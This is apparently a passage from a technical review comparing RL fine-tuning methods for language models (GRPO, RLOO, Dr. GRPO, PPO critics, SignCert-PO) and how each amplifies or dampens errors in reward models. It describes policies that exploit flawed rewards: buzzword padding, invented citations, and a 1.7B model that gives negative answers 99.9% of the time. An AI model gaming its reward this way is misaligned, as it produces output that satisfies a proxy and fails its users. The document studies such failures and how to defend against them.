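DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, allows separate upper and lower clipping limits. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with size to those limits, but their appendix lists only one clipping value, 0.2, so the limits may not have differed in these runs.

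For the gap between GRPO and RLOO, they suggest that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards while RLOO passes them on in full. The arithmetic supports the first half of this. Take a group of eight in which one response does better than the other seven, which all get −1:

| The better response | Its advantage, RLOO | Its advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase, +5 | 6 | 2.65 |
| Near miss, +1 | 2 | 2.65 |

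With the exact phrase, every advantage in the group is about 2.3 times as large under RLOO as under GRPO. Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate and group size for both methods and don't report controlling for update size. In the 2B runs, reward rose fastest under RLOO and slowest under GRPO. GRPO may have exploited the reward less because it had made less progress by the end of training.

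Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, largely cancels a constant change in the size of all updates, but not a change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Both methods used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, but RLOO included the penalty in the reward, while GRPO divided only the reward by the group's standard deviation. That standard deviation is about 2 when one response in eight uses the exact phrase and the rest get −1, and 3 when half use it. In such groups, GRPO's penalty was two to three times as strong relative to the reward as RLOO's, which would hold the policy closer to its starting point.

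Comparing the methods at equal reward would control for most of the difference in speed, and giving RLOO a larger KL penalty would test the other explanation. Until someone runs these tests, the paper's advice to avoid RLOO when a reward is unreliable seems premature. The second row of the table is also a reason to be cautious about GRPO, which treats the near miss exactly like the jackpot.

### Does GRPO amplify unreliable rewards?

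Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that GRPO amplifies reward errors. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip and the policy gives four responses. A good one scores 8, and a padded one full of buzzwords gets a spurious 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

Most of the damage in this example comes from subtracting the group mean. The good response scores below the mean of 9, so its advantage is negative even before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It would also be negative under Dr. GRPO, which skips that division. The division reduces the padded response's advantage from 11 to 1.66. A critic that had learned to predict a score of about 6 for such prompts would give the good response an advantage of +2, because one extreme score in the group wouldn't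 change its prediction. It would also give the padded response +14, so the policy would still learn from that response. A critic can therefore keep one extreme score from distorting the other responses' advantages, but this mainly reduces noise, because the errors that a leave-one-out mean passes on to other responses cancel over many groups.

Pan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty and a version of GRPO that gives uncertain scores less weight. They tested only how well the reward model predicts existing ratings. They did not train a policy with it, so there is no evidence yet that the method reduces exploitation.

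GRPO amplifies an unreliable reward when the differences within a group are small. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a second, easily exploited reward to a correctness check on mathematics problems. One version rewarded any answer below zero, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness. When a problem is so hard that no response in the group is correct, the responses differ only in the reward for negative answers. If one response in eight has a negative answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.09 without the division.

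A 1.7B model trained this way with GRPO gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. It solved 4.0% of held-out problems within four attempts, compared with 48.1% when correctness was the only reward. A 4B model trained with the same weights did not collapse. With equal weights, both sizes collapsed under GRPO and also under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, so this kind of failure can occur without it. The main experiments didn't include Dr. GRPO with the small weight, so they don't show whether the division caused the 1.7B model's failure.

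PPO with batch normalization would probably keep the 0.1 small as long as some other problems in the batch had correct answers. A critic-free method that normalized over the whole batch would probably do the same, so the group baseline isn't really the cause. Someone comparing GRPO with PPO could easily credit the critic with protection that comes from batch normalization.

### Advantages with the wrong sign

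In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that exploitation often happens because an error in the reward model makes a bad response's advantage positive, so training reinforces the response instead of discouraging it. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of each response's advantage, and gives less weight to responses whose sign would flip with a small change.

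They define a response's radius $\Delta_j$ as the largest distance $\tau$ such that moving the reward model's weights by up to $\tau$ in any direction leaves the sign of its advantage unchanged. Computing this for a whole network is too expensive, so they move only the last layer. Write $h_j$ for the reward model's hidden state for response $j$, $\bar h$ for the group's average and $w$ for the last layer's weights. The Dr. GRPO advantage is then $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. If the weights change by δ, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, which is at most the length of δ times the length of $h_j-\bar h$. The sign can flip only once that product reaches $|A_j|$, so

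$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

A response has a small radius if its advantage is small or if it is far from the rest of its group in the reward model's representation. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\Delta_j$ is the response's radius and ε is a chosen percentile of the radii in the batch. For example, with ε = 0.1, a response with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 has a radius of 0.25 and keeps 60% of its advantage. A response with an advantage of 0.9 at a distance of 18 has a radius of 0.05, so its advantage is multiplied by −1 and becomes −0.9. The method therefore reverses the update for any response whose radius is below ε.

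The experiments used Gao and colleagues' design, with learned reward models as proxies and a stronger model as the judge. The figures are win rates against reference responses:

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
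| Summarization, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm (instructions), Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO also beat three other defences against exploitation in every row except the second, where one of them reached 78.3%. The 39-point gain in the first row depends partly on when training stopped. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% and then declined, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. If both runs had stopped at their peaks, the gap would have been about 6 points, although a developer without the stronger judge wouldn't know when to stop. With a very small KL penalty, neither method prevented the decline.

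In the runs with Pythia 1B, the share of advantages whose sign disagreed with the stronger judge grew under Dr. GRPO and stayed much lower under SignCert-PO. This fits the assumption about signs but doesn't prove it, because a policy that drifts into unfamiliar text would produce more wrong signs whatever caused the drift. Ono and colleagues also note that errors in the size of a reward can matter, because one very wrong score shifts the group's mean and can flip the signs of the other responses' advantages.

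### When the critic flips the sign

An appendix extends the radius to other methods. The formula is exact for REINFORCE if the baseline doesn't depend on the reward model's last layer, with $\lVert h_j\rVert$ in place of $\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. It is only approximate for GRPO, because the standard deviation changes with the rewards. PPO has no single advantage for a response, so each token needs its own approximate radius. The appendix perturbs only the reward model and holds the critic's predictions fixed.

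With GAE this becomes misleading. The reward model's score enters the advantage of token $t$ with a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$, so, holding the critic fixed, the radius is

$$\Delta_t=\frac{|\hat A_t|}{\lambda^{T-t}\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state for the finished response. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 positions before the end has a radius about 170 times as large as a final token with the same advantage. Its sign looks very safe from errors in the reward model, but only because the sign depends almost entirely on the critic. The critic learned from the same reward model and makes mistakes of its own.

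At a low λ, a critic that overrates the text after a bad token can also turn that token's advantage from negative to positive. Unlike exploitation, this moves the policy toward text that the reward model scores lower.

At λ = 1, a wrong sign caused by the critic is much less serious, because the critic's errors cancel on average, by the baseline proof. Wrong signs caused by the reward model's errors don't cancel. Counting wrong signs at λ = 1 would therefore overstate the critic's harm.

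Sampled continuations could separate the critic's errors from the reward model's. Researchers could sample continuations from before and after a given token, then score them with both the proxy reward model and the stronger judge. If the critic's advantage estimate for the token has the opposite sign from the change in average proxy score, the critic is wrong about the reward it is supposed to predict. If the average proxy and judge scores move in opposite directions, the proxy reward is wrong. Tracking both errors during training would show which kind grows as the policy starts to exploit its reward. This would require many continuations per token, as VinePPO does, so researchers could test only a small sample of tokens.

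### Can a critic filter out errors in the reward?

A method called VRPO uses a critic designed to filter noisy rewards. How much any critic can filter depends on λ and on the kind of error in the reward.

Suppose a judge's scores are right on average, but each is randomly a point too high or too low. At λ = 1, every token in a response receives the full random error of its score, because the critic can subtract only what it could predict beforehand. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 positions before the end receives only 0.6% of that error. The rest of its signal comes from the critic, which has averaged over many scores. This filters out most of the judge's random error for that token but introduces the critic's own errors in its place.

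Exploitation usually depends on repeated errors in the reward, such as a judge consistently rewarding invented citations. The critic learns to predict that reward like any other, so it doesn't filter out the error.

A critic too crude to detect citations would give them less credit at a low λ, which could slow exploitation for a while. But it would also miss good qualities that are equally hard to detect, and the final tokens would still receive the judge's score directly. Such a critic would help only if the reward's flaws were harder to predict than its merits. That seems unlikely for the best-known flaws, such as a preference for long answers, because length is one of the easiest things for a network to detect.
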